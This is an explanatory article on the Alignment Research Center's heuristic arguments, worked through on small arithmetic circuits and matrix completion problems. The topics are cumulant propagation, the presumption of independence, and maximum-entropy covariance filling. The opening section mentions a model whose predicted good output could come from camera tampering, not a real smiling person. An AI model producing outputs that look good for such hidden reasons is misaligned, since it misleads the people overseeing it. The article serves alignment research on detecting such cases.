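# Tracked correlations as the content of a heuristic argument about a model

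## Heuristic arguments, independence and cumulants

A heuristic argument supports an estimate without proving it, and a later argument can overturn the estimate. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed that an explanation of a neural network's behaviour can be a choice of which correlations among the network's internal quantities to compute. All other correlations are treated as absent until someone gives a reason to include them. ARC wants such explanations because two different mechanisms inside a model can produce the same output. Telling them apart is part of what ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting at information a model has that its answers alone do not reveal.

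Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate the problem with a camera. A model may predict a smiling face on the recording either because it predicts a smiling person in the room or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera, and its output is the same in both cases. According to ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an explanation serves ARC's purpose only if it is specific enough to separate these cases, but it need not be short or readable by a person. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, places heuristic arguments somewhere between interpretability and formal verification. A machine should be able to check them, as it checks a proof, but they are not guaranteed to be right.

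Using heuristic arguments to detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons is still a long way off. An ARC researcher, speaking for himself, wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet turned this goal into a well-defined conjecture. ARC had mostly set it aside while it studied why models perform well.

### The presumption of independence

If two events have no known connection, the obvious guess for the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities. For numerical quantities, the corresponding guess is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E is the mean. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence. They do not present it as new, and they take their main example, the twin primes, from the mathematician Terence Tao.

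Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random integer from 1 to N has a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, and so does the integer two places further on. The probability that both are prime is hard to calculate, but under the presumption of independence, the estimate is 1/ln²N. This gives an estimated N/ln²N twin prime pairs up to N, which grows without limit. If the separate pairs are also treated as independent of each other, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1.

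Accounting for parity raises the estimate, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for larger prime divisors lowers it. Under independence, the chance that 3 divides neither x nor x + 2 would be (2/3)² = 4/9, but the true chance is 1/3, which is 3/4 as large. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and for 7 it is 35/36. The product of these factors over all odd primes is about 0.660, the twin prime constant C₂. The corrected estimate is therefore 2C₂N/ln²N, roughly 30% above the naive one. Mathematicians know of no further correction that matters for large N, but without a proof they cannot exclude one.

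Such a number is uncertain in two ways. The first is ordinary chance. The method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, so finding none would not be surprising. The second is that the reasoning may have missed a relation. For example, the same steps applied to pairs (x, x + 1) give N/ln²N pairs of primes and, again with probability 1, infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive integers is even, so (2, 3) is the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the reasoning missed a relation.

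The method is still attractive because it takes much less work than proof, which has to rule out every possible overlooked relation. According to *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the best proved result by early September 2026 was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The first finite bound, from 2013, was 70 million.

The same kind of argument applies to computations. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function with 256 output bits, and we can ask whether any 256-bit input makes all of them zero. If the inputs to each operation inside the function are independent, essentially every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A given input then produces 256 zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs does so is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. A neural network is also a long computation, and we can ask in the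 same way what its average output is over random inputs.

### Estimators and proof checkers

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy with a proof checker. A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and returns "true" or "false" if the proof is valid and "undecided" otherwise. A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes an expression X for some number and a set of arguments π, and returns a best guess G(X | π). It always returns a number, even when π is empty, and it can revise that number when π grows. The definition also covers statements, since the probability of a statement is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise.

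An estimator has to accept several heuristic arguments at once because each is open to challenge, whereas a proof checker needs only one valid proof to settle a question for good. If Alice gives a reason to raise an estimate and Bob gives a reason to lower it, the estimator should combine the two.

The 2022 paper asks for the following properties, in which ρ is an argument added to π:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant, and estimates are linear: G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π).
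- The estimator respects proofs. For any proof that X ≥ 0 there is a matching argument ρ such that G(X | π, ρ) ≥ 0, whatever else π contains.
- An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate alone, so that G(X | π, ρ) = G(X | π).
- Repeating arguments or changing their order makes no difference.
- If π gives no reason to think X and Y are related, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π)G(Y | π).

An estimator can easily fail to be linear, as a simple example shows. Suppose the only permitted arguments are proofs of upper and lower bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint of the best bounds so far. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) all lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2, and the estimates add up to 2. But the products always add up to 1, so the estimator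 is not linear. It also cannot return the sensible guess of 1/4 for each product.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all the properties. Their own candidate, which uses the cumulants defined below, has every property except respect for proofs, since it can return a negative estimate for the mean of a square. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a follow-up paper, added further conditions, including G(G(X | π, ρ) | π) = G(X | π). This means that the current estimate of X should equal the current estimate of what that estimate will be after ρ is also considered. In a comment on ARC's 2024 research overview, Jacob Hilton thought that work built around specific properties was probably too narrow, and that ARC had given it too much attention.

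The definition allows plain sampling, such as running a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and reporting the average. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is often the more convincing evidence, since no overlooked relation can distort it. But sampling would give the same answer if someone had scrambled the circuit's code beyond recognition without changing its outputs, so it does not show why the circuit behaves as it does. They therefore look for estimators that deduce their answer from the circuit's structure.

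An example from the June 2026 post by the ARC researcher shows the difference. Each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. A sampler checks m numbers and divides their total score by m. A deductive estimator starts from zero, presuming that the scores are unrelated and are +1 as often as −1. Under that presumption, the checked numbers carry no information about the rest, so it divides the same total by 2³⁰. If 1,000 checked numbers all scored +1, the sampler's estimate would be 1 and the deductive estimate would be about one millionth. The deductive estimate would probably be worse. To improve it, someone would have to find the reason for the run of +1s and supply it as an argument.

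### Means, covariances and cumulants

Listing a correlation in a heuristic argument requires a measure of how several quantities vary together. For two variables, this is the covariance, Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. It is exactly the error made by presuming independence and estimating E[XY] as E[X]E[Y]. The covariance of a variable with itself is its variance.

Cumulants continue the series to any number of variables. Write κ(X₁, …, Xₙ) for the joint cumulant of n variables, where the same variable may appear more than once and n is the order. An identity that expresses the mean of a product in terms of cumulants defines them all:

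E[X₁X₂…Xₙ] = Σ ∏ κ(B)

The sum runs over every partition of the n variables, that is, every way of dividing them into groups. For each partition the product runs over its groups B, and κ(B) is the joint cumulant of the variables in that group. One variable has a single partition, two variables have two, and three have five. Written out, the first three orders are:

E[X] = κ(X)

E[XY] = κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y)

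E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z)

Solving from the top gives κ(X) = E[X], then κ(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y), and then

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

The third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and pairwise covariances do not account for. Let X and Y be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let Z = XY. Every mean and pairwise covariance is zero, but XYZ always equals 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] = 1. An estimator that uses only means and covariances would estimate E[XYZ] as 0.

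Setting κ(X, Y) to zero in the second line gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Setting κ(X, Y, Z) to zero in the third line, while keeping the covariances, extends the presumption of independence to a case where the pairwise relations are known but the three-way relation is not. In this scheme, an argument π is a set of tuples of variables, called the tracked set. The estimator computes the cumulants of those tuples and sets every other cumulant to zero. Christiano and colleagues defend zero as better than nothing and hard to improve on, though they do not think it is the right guess in general.

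Jointly Gaussian variables have no nonzero cumulants above order two, so their means and covariances determine their joint distribution. Treating a set of variables as jointly Gaussian therefore means setting all their higher cumulants to zero. For example, a standard normal X has mean 0 and variance 1. When the partition formula is applied to E[X⁴], only three of the fifteen partitions of the four copies of X give nonzero terms, namely those that divide them into two pairs. Each contributes 1 × 1, so E[X⁴] = 3.

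### A zero cumulant is weaker than independence

It is easy to read "not tracked" as "presumed independent", but for a single cumulant that claims too much. Take a standard normal X and its square. X² depends on X completely, and yet κ(X, X²) = E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0, because positive and negative values of X cancel. An argument that omits this covariance loses nothing. The dependence appears one order higher:

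κ(X, X, X²) = E[X⁴] − Var(X)E[X²] − 2Cov(X, X²)E[X] − E[X]²E[X²] = 3 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 2.

An argument that leaves out this cumulant as well but uses the correct mean and variance gives E[X · X · X²] = 1, but the true value is 3. Each omission is a separate assumption that a particular interaction is absent, and here only one of the two assumptions is correct.

If two variables are independent, all their mixed cumulants are zero, however many times either variable is repeated. For bounded variables, the converse also holds. Three or more variables can meet an intermediate condition, which Christiano and colleagues call having "no n-way interactions": every cumulant that involves all n variables, and no others, is zero. Three jointly Gaussian variables meet this condition however strongly each pair is correlated, so it does not rule out pairwise interactions.

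### Choosing what to track

A layer of 1,000 neurons has about half a million variances and covariances, and 167 million cumulants of order three. In a large network, only some of these can be tracked, and the framework does not specify which. A commenter on ARC's 2024 overview raised this problem, asking what independence assumption would suit the part of an image classifier that responds to the texture of a cat's fur. The commenter wrote that no one had offered even a guess, and that there was little evidence that explanations of networks would naturally take the form of independence assumptions. Hilton answered that such assumptions were a reasonable best guess and that ARC should not be too committed to them.

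Any particular case raises two questions. The first is how to find the tracked set. ARC thought this was the step in its plan most likely to fail, though it hoped that a formal definition of an explanation would turn the task into a search with an easily computed objective. The second is what makes one set better than another, since a longer list takes more compute and may still omit the interaction that matters.

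## A small arithmetic circuit: an argument as a list of correlations

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues show how a list of correlations can serve as a heuristic argument about an arithmetic circuit, which is simple enough to work through by hand. An arithmetic circuit is a list of nodes, each holding a real number. Each node is an input, a fixed constant, or the sum or product of two earlier nodes, and the last node is the output. The inputs z₁, …, zₙ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The goal is to estimate the mean of the output.

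Their example is the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). It has six nodes:

z₁, z₂, 1, u = 1 + z₂, v = z₁ + z₂, y = uv

Multiplying out gives y = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂². The first three terms have mean 0 and z₂² has mean 1, so the true mean of y is 1. Multiplying out is the easiest method for a circuit this small, but in a long circuit the number of terms can grow exponentially, so a practical method has to go through the nodes one at a time and keep only a summary of each.

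### Mean propagation

The simplest summary is an estimated mean μ for each node. A constant's mean is its value, and an input's mean is 0. The method adds the two means at a sum gate, which introduces no new error because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. It multiplies them at a product gate, using the presumption of independence. In the example, μ(u) = 1 and μ(v) = 0, so μ(y) = 0.

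The whole error comes from the product gate. Both u and v contain z₂, so they tend to be high together, and their covariance of 1 is the missing amount.

The same thing happens in a three-input Boolean circuit that Christiano and colleagues also analyze. Treating its gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1, but the true probability is 1/4, because two of the gates share an input. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who co-wrote the paper, expected mean propagation to do fairly well on networks with random weights, where correlations have no preferred direction. He expected it to do badly on squares. If a quantity has mean 0, the method estimates that its square also has mean 0, but almost any such quantity has some variance.

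### Covariance propagation

Covariance propagation also keeps an estimated covariance σ(x, j) for every pair of nodes, including each node's variance σ(x, x). A constant has zero variance and zero covariance with everything. An input has variance 1 and zero covariance with every earlier node. For a sum x = a + b and an earlier node j, the rules are:

μ(x) = μ(a) + μ(b)

σ(x, j) = σ(a, j) + σ(b, j)

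σ(x, x) = σ(a, a) + 2σ(a, b) + σ(b, b)

For a product x = ab, they are:

μ(x) = μ(a)μ(b) + σ(a, b)

σ(x, j) = σ(a, j)μ(b) + σ(b, j)μ(a)

σ(x, x) = σ(a, a)σ(b, b) + σ(a, b)² + σ(a, a)μ(b)² + σ(b, b)μ(a)² + 2σ(a, b)μ(a)μ(b)

In the example, the variance of z₂ passes through the two sums and reaches the product gate as a covariance:

σ(z₂, z₂) = 1

σ(u, z₂) = σ(1, z₂) + σ(z₂, z₂) = 0 + 1 = 1

σ(v, u) = σ(z₁, u) + σ(z₂, u) = 0 + 1 = 1

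μ(y) = μ(u)μ(v) + σ(u, v) = 1 × 0 + 1 = 1

The estimate is now correct.

The three rules for sums are exact, in the sense that they add no error to the numbers they start from. So is the rule for the mean of a product, which only rearranges the definition of covariance. The other two product rules rest on an assumption. The covariance of ab with j depends on how a, b and j vary together, and pairwise covariances do not settle that. The exact formula is

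Cov(ab, j) = κ(a, b, j) + Cov(a, j)E[b] + Cov(b, j)E[a].

Christiano and colleagues treat the three nodes as jointly Gaussian, which makes κ(a, b, j) zero. The variance rule leaves out third- and fourth-order cumulants of a and b for the same reason. They choose the Gaussian partly because it is the maximum entropy distribution for a given set of means and covariances, which means it adds the fewest assumptions beyond them. Their other reason is that if the nodes are not jointly Gaussian, it is unclear in which direction the estimate should move.

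The assumption is true in the example, because u and v are sums of Gaussian inputs and constants and so are jointly Gaussian. The variance rule gives σ(y, y) = 2 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 5, which is the true variance of y.

The assumption matters when one product becomes the input of another. Let a = z · z and b = a · a, and let the output be ab, which equals z⁶ and has a true mean of 15. Covariance propagation correctly computes the mean of a (1), the variance of a (2) and the mean of b (3). But a is a square and far from Gaussian, so the covariance rule gives the wrong value for σ(a, b). It gives 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, while the true covariance is 12. The estimate for the output is therefore 1 × 3 + 4 = 7.

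Mean propagation gives 0 for this circuit, so 7 is an improvement, but covariance propagation doesn't always do better. The mean of z⁶ − 15z² is 0, which mean propagation returns correctly, while covariance propagation returns 7 − 15 = −8. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct circuits on which covariance propagation is worse than no estimate.

### The argument as a set of pairs

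The example has 21 pairs of nodes, counting each node paired with itself. Covariance propagation computes a covariance for every pair, but only three contributed to the estimate of 1. A circuit with n gates has on the order of n² pairs. To save time, Christiano and colleagues let an argument specify which pairs to track.

In sparse covariance propagation, the argument π is a set of pairs of nodes. The method computes every mean as before, but it computes a covariance only if the pair is in π. Wherever a rule calls for any other covariance, the method uses 0. An empty π therefore gives the same estimate as mean propagation, and a π with every pair in it gives the same estimate as covariance propagation. For the example circuit, this argument is enough:

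π = {(z₂, z₂), (u, z₂), (v, u)}

Removing any one of the three pairs brings the estimate back to 0:

| Pair left out of π | σ(z₂, z₂) | σ(u, z₂) | σ(v, u) | G(y \| π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (z₂, z₂) | 0 by default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (u, z₂) | 1 | 0 by default | 0 | 0 |
| (v, u) | 1 | 1 | 0 by default | 0 |

If π omits (z₂, z₂), the method treats that covariance as zero, so it also gets zero when it computes the other two. Each pair affects the estimate only if π also includes the other two, so someone adding pairs one at a time would see no change until all three were included. Adding the remaining 18 pairs would not change the estimate again.

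The right list also depends on the order of the nodes, because the rules always break up the later node of a pair. If v came before u in the circuit, the method would compute their covariance as σ(1, v) + σ(z₂, v), and π would have to contain (v, z₂) instead of (u, z₂). The argument above would then give 0, even though the function would be the same.

We combine several arguments by taking the union of their lists. Suppose one argument lists (z₂, z₂) and (u, z₂) and another lists only (v, u). Each gives an estimate of 0 by itself, and together they give 1. The union doesn't depend on the order of the arguments or on repetition, so the estimate doesn't either, as the 2022 paper requires of a heuristic estimator.

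Xu told Filan that a heuristic argument is something like a list of mechanisms, but he doubted that anyone could count a program's mechanisms separately, since they split and interact in layers. The circuit is a small example of this, because the three entries in π describe a single route from z₂ to the product gate.

Given π, the calculation takes O(|C| + |π|) time, where |C| is the size of the circuit and |π| is the number of pairs, because each mean or covariance requires only a few additions, multiplications and look-ups.

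Tracking only some correlations can save considerable computation even in linear circuits. Suppose m Gaussian inputs pass through two m × m matrices, and the aim is to estimate the variance of each of the m outputs. An exact calculation with ordinary matrix multiplication takes about m³ operations. If the argument includes only about m pairs of intermediate values, the estimate takes about m² operations. When m is 1,000, that is a million operations instead of a billion. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where such a short list works well. If each row of the first matrix is a slightly rotated copy of the row above, covariances between intermediate values fall off exponentially with the distance between their rows, and pairs of nearby rows account for most of the variance. In other cases, setting the missing covariances to zero can be inconsistent with the covariances that π includes,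 and the estimated variance can even be negative.

### From pairs to tuples

No list of pairs can raise the estimate for z⁶ above 7. The missing amount is a three-way interaction, κ(a, a, a) = 8, which covariance propagation does not compute. π must contain tuples longer than pairs to include it.

Cumulants are convenient to track because they add for independent variables. If the variables X₁, …, Xₙ are independent of Y₁, …, Yₙ, then the cumulant of the sums X₁ + Y₁, …, Xₙ + Yₙ is the cumulant of the X's plus that of the Y's. Christiano and colleagues describe the cumulant as essentially the only statistic with this property.

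A sum gate is as easy to handle as before. If S stands for the other entries of the tuple, then

κ(a + b, S) = κ(a, S) + κ(b, S).

For a product gate, the rule is

κ(ab, S) = κ(a, b, S) + Σ κ(a, S₁)κ(b, S₂),

where the sum runs over every way of splitting S into two parts, S₁ and S₂, either of which may be empty. If S is empty, the rule reduces to E[ab] = Cov(a, b) + E[a]E[b]. If S is a single node j, it gives the exact formula for Cov(ab, j) above. Both rules are identities, so all the error comes from the cumulants that π leaves out.

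The term κ(a, b, S) has one more entry than the cumulant on the left. Working backwards through a product gate can therefore require a cumulant of higher order, and working through several can require one of much higher order.

### The algorithm

The paper's Algorithm 1 applies these rules as follows:

1. Sort each tuple in π so that its latest node comes first, and then put the tuples themselves in lexicographic order. Every cumulant that a step needs will then come earlier in the list.
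2. For each tuple, look at its first node x and call the remaining entries S.
   - If x is a constant c, the cumulant is c when S is empty and 0 otherwise.
   - If x is an input, the cumulant is 1 when S consists of exactly one more copy of x, and 0 otherwise.
   - If x is a sum or a product, apply the corresponding rule, and use 0 for any tuple that is not in π.
3. Return the cumulant of the output node by itself, which is its estimated mean.

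The printed pseudocode has two slips. In the sum over splits, κ(a, S₁)κ(a, S₂) should be κ(a, S₁)κ(b, S₂). The tests for constants and inputs should check the length of the current tuple, not the number of tuples in π.

For the example circuit, this argument is sufficient:

π = {(y), (v, u), (u, z₂), (z₂, z₂)}

The output now appears in the list because means are cumulants of order one, and this algorithm does not compute them automatically. It computes κ(z₂, z₂) = 1, then κ(u, z₂) = 1, then κ(v, u) = 1, and finally κ(y) = κ(u, v) + κ(u)κ(v) = 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The true mean of u is 1, but leaving it out doesn't change the result because v has mean 0. The pseudocode as printed would return 0, because π contains four tuples and the test for the variance of an input checks for two.

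Algorithm 1 does not quite reproduce covariance propagation when π contains only means and pairs. For a = z · z, covariance propagation computes the variance of a, which is 2, directly from the variance of z. Algorithm 1 breaks up one copy of a at a time, so it computes κ(a, a) from κ(a, z, z). The true value of κ(a, z, z) is 2, but the algorithm uses 0 because the triple (a, z, z) is not in π. It therefore estimates the mean of z⁴ as 1, while covariance propagation gives the correct value of 3.

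With the right tuples, though, Algorithm 1 also estimates z⁶ correctly. In the circuit above, nine tuples of order four or less are enough to give κ(a, a, a) = 8, a covariance of 12 between a and b, and an estimate of 12 + 3 = 15.

### Cost, and why it depends on the list

A tuple of length r has 2^(r−1) splits in the product rule, so checking them all is slow for long tuples. But a split contributes only if both (a, S₁) and (b, S₂) are in π. For each tuple, the algorithm can go through the tracked tuples that might serve as (a, S₁), each of which determines S₂. There are at most |π| candidates for each of |π| tuples, and Christiano and colleagues give a total time of roughly |π|², ignoring logarithmic factors.

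For covariances, choosing a short list reduces the cost only from about |C|² to about |C|. For cumulants of very high order, they point out, it can make the difference between exponential and polynomial time. A circuit that multiplies ten inputs together twice, in opposite orders, illustrates this:

p = z₁ · z₂ · … · z₁₀ (from left to right)

q = z₁₀ · z₉ · … · z₁ (from left to right)

The output of the 29-node circuit is pq, the square of the product of all ten inputs, and its true mean is 1. If the gates for q come after the gates for p, Algorithm 1 splits q one factor at a time before it reaches p. Each step adds an input to the tuple, which leads to a cumulant of order 11 that involves p and all ten inputs. An argument that listed all of the circuit's roughly 636 million cumulants of order ten or less would still give an estimate of 0, while a list of 29 well-chosen tuples, the longest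 of which has 11 entries, gives the correct mean of 1.

The high order comes from how the circuit computes its output, not from the output itself. If both chains multiplied the inputs in the same order, and their gates alternated in the list of nodes, the output would be the same but tuples of order three or less would be enough.

### Evidence for the method

Christiano and colleagues say that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that tracking higher cumulants improved the estimates further but took more compute. They give no experimental results for either claim, so readers cannot tell how large the gains were or how often the method failed.

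They have no general theorem either. One could prove that the method does well on circuits drawn from some random distribution, but they doubt that the result would carry over to realistic circuits. They also don't claim that lists of cumulants are expressive enough for realistic problems. They present Algorithm 1 mainly as a concrete illustration of what a heuristic argument could look like. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) later compared their own version of cumulant propagation with Monte Carlo sampling on networks with random weights. They credit the 2022 paper with introducing cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits.

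## Three correlated variables: when an untracked covariance should not be zero

The default value of 0 for a covariance outside π is part of the estimate, and it can produce an answer that is impossible. Christiano and colleagues show this with three variables X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The argument π includes Cov(X, Y) = 0.9 and Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9 but leaves out Cov(X, Z). Expanding a square gives

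E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

If the estimator sets Cov(X, Z) to 0, its estimate for the mean of the square is −1.2. A square cannot have a negative mean, so the estimate is wrong even though both tracked covariances are right.

The two tracked covariances already restrict the third, because X and Z cannot both be strongly correlated with Y without being correlated with each other. Every weighted sum of the variables must have a variance of at least zero, which means the covariance matrix must be positive semidefinite. This limits Cov(X, Z) to between 0.62 and 1. The lower limit comes from X − 1.8Y + Z, whose variance is −1.24 + 2Cov(X, Z), and the upper limit comes from X − Z. The default of 0 is therefore too low by at least 0.62.

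The maximum entropy rule gives a better value:

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y)Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.81

This is the middle of the range, so it is off by at most 0.19. The estimate for the square becomes −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42.

The rule still relies on an independence assumption, but now between the parts of X and Z that are uncorrelated with Y. If these parts are R and S, then X = 0.9Y + R and Z = 0.9Y + S, so Cov(X, Z) = 0.81 + Cov(R, S), and the rule sets Cov(R, S) to 0. Some Gaussian distribution has these covariances, so if the estimator uses that distribution throughout, it never gives a negative estimate for the square of a polynomial in X, Y and Z.

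When correlations are weak, the choice of default hardly matters. If both tracked covariances were 0.1, the maximum entropy value would be 0.01. For three variables with variance 1, the untracked covariance can be zero only if the squares of the two tracked covariances add up to no more than 1. In the example they add up to 1.62, so zero is impossible.

### Dempster's covariance selection

In 1972, long before ARC met this problem, the statistician Arthur Dempster proposed a way to complete a covariance matrix when only some of its entries are known. Ferrante and Pavon (2010) explain in *Matrix Completion by the Principle of Parsimony* that Dempster put the zeros in the inverse of the matrix instead of in the matrix itself, and they grant that this may at first look less natural.

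For jointly Gaussian variables, a zero in the covariance matrix means that two variables are independent. A zero in the inverse means that they are independent once all the other variables are known, so their partial correlation is zero. With Cov(X, Z) = 0.81, the inverse for X, Y and Z is approximately

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.26 | −4.74 | 0 |
| Y | −4.74 | 9.53 | −4.74 |
| Z | 0 | −4.74 | 5.26 |

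X and Z are strongly correlated, but only through Y.

Dempster's theorem covers any pattern of missing entries. If the known entries have a positive definite completion (one in which every nontrivial weighted sum has a variance above zero), then exactly one such completion has zeros in its inverse at all the missing positions. The zero-mean Gaussian with this covariance matrix has the most entropy of any zero-mean Gaussian with the known entries. The entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant, so this completion also has the largest determinant. In the example, the determinant is 0.0361 when the missing entry is 0.81, and it falls to zero when the entry is 0.62 or 1.

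Dempster also had a method for deciding which covariances to include. Keane and Corso, in *The Wrong Tool for Inference*, describe it as a greedy procedure that starts from a simple distribution, adds constraints step by step, takes the maximum entropy distribution each time, and stops when a statistical test no longer rejects the result. They complain that later users of Gaussian models fix a pattern of zeros first and throw away whatever data does not fit it. A heuristic estimator that works only from a circuit's structure has no sample to test against. It can use Dempster's rule for the missing entries, but it needs another way to decide when it has tracked enough covariances.

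### Chains and trees

The error grows with the number of variables. Christiano and colleagues take a chain y₁, …, y₅ in which each variable has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours, and π includes only those variances and covariances. For the alternating sum y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅, putting zeros elsewhere gives a variance of 5 − 8(0.9) = −2.2. The maximum entropy value for two variables k steps apart is 0.9ᵏ, which gives

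5 + 2(−4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 + 0.6561) ≈ 1.06.

Setting the untracked covariances to zero in a chain of m variables gives an estimate of m − 1.8(m − 1), which is −78.2 when m is 100. In a long chain, any neighbour covariance much above 0.5 makes the estimate negative.

Filling in the whole matrix would take about m² steps, but there is no need to write it out. Each variable in the chain is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new part with variance 0.19, and the maximum entropy rule treats these new parts as uncorrelated. Suppose we want the variance of a₁y₁ + … + a₅y₅. Start at the far end with b₅ = a₅, and work back with bⱼ = aⱼ + 0.9bⱼ₊₁. The variance is then

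b₁² + 0.19(b₂² + b₃² + b₄² + b₅²).

For the alternating sum, b₅ to b₁ are 1, −0.1, 0.91, −0.181 and about 0.837, and the formula again gives 1.06. The answer cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares with positive weights.

The same procedure works when the tracked pairs form a tree, meaning that they link the variables without loops. We choose one variable as the root, write every other variable as a multiple of its parent plus a new part, and pass the weights from the leaves towards the root. Each link needs one multiplication and one addition, so the total time is O(m).

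Chordal patterns, a somewhat larger class, are nearly as convenient. Each pattern has a graph, with a line between two variables whenever π contains their covariance. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut, meaning a line between two variables that are not next to each other on the loop. Uhler (2017) gives the central theorem in *Gaussian Graphical Models*. If the graph is chordal, a positive definite completion exists whenever every fully known block of the matrix is positive definite, but for any other graph this check is not enough. According to *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximum-Entropy Extension of Block-Circulant Covariance Matrices* (2011), chordal patterns also have an explicit formula for the maximum entropy completion. *Estimation When Both Covariance And Precision Matrices Are Sparse* (2021) describes how to compute that completion's inverse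 from the known blocks alone.

Adding a single pair to π can destroy this structure. If π also contains Cov(y₁, y₅), the chain becomes a ring with no shortcut, and the explicit formula no longer applies.

The entries around a ring can even be inconsistent. In Uhler's example, four variables with variance 1 form a ring, and the covariances between neighbours are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9. Each covariance is possible by itself. But the first and third variables must have a covariance of at least 0.62 given their covariances with the second, and at most −0.62 given their covariances with the fourth, so no completion exists. This can't happen with exact covariances, but it may happen in a deep circuit, where the tracked covariances are estimates.

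### The matrix completion prize

In the linear circuit of the previous section, the intermediate values are y = Az, where the inputs z are independent standard normals. The covariance matrix of y is AAᵀ, and the sum of the intermediate values weighted by v has variance vᵀAAᵀv. If A is an n × n matrix, computing each entry of AAᵀ takes about n operations, so tracking m entries takes about nm. ARC asked whether an algorithm could sensibly fill in the remaining entries, for any pattern of tracked entries, without taking much longer than that.

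In *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, a post from May 2023, Paul Christiano offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems:

1. Given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, decide whether it has any positive semidefinite completion.
2. Given A and a list of m positions, with m at least proportional to n, find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ at those positions.

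Both problems had a time limit of roughly nm, ignoring logarithmic factors. A proof that a problem was too hard would also have won. A solution could accept eigenvalues as low as −ε, for a small error ε, but its running time could grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

Slower methods already existed. In the comments on *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, one reader sketched an iterative search for the completion with the largest determinant. Each step takes about as long as a matrix multiplication, which is too slow when m is close to n.

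Nobody solved either problem in full. According to ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, three entries won $500 each for partial progress. Elad Hazan solved a related problem, and Shalev Ben-David found a reduction to computing a known matrix norm. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos gave a reason, though not a proof, to think the precision requirement was too strict. Checking that the completion with zeros in every missing position is positive semidefinite amounts to finding an extreme eigenvalue of a sparse matrix, and the methods that exploit sparsity take time polynomial in 1/ε.

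ARC came to think that polynomial dependence on the precision was possible but would still be challenging. Angell (2024) then achieved it in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* by treating the problems as semidefinite programs, a standard type of convex optimization. The version with logarithmic dependence remained unsolved.

### A missing sixth cumulant

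For covariances, an estimator can always fall back on computing all of them. Higher cumulants are harder. Christiano and colleagues consider a single variable X with mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0, and a fourth cumulant κ₄ of 100. The sixth cumulant κ₆ is untracked. The partition formula gives

E[X⁴] = κ₄ + 3 = 103

E[X⁶] = κ₆ + 15κ₄ + 15 = κ₆ + 1,515

and therefore

E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200(103) + 1,515 + κ₆ = κ₆ − 9,085.

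With κ₆ set to 0, the estimate for this square is −9,085. The 2022 paper gives −8,485 because it uses the fourth cumulant, 100, in place of the fourth moment.

Other squares give other limits on κ₆. For any number t,

E[(tX − X³)²] = t² − 206t + 1,515 + κ₆.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 103, where it equals κ₆ − 9,094, so κ₆ must be at least 9,094. *Staying positive* (Amoretti and Brattan, 2026) derives the general form of this bound for a model of random noise in fluids. For a symmetric distribution with variance κ₂, the bound is κ₂κ₆ ≥ κ₄² − 9κ₂²κ₄ − 6κ₂⁴.

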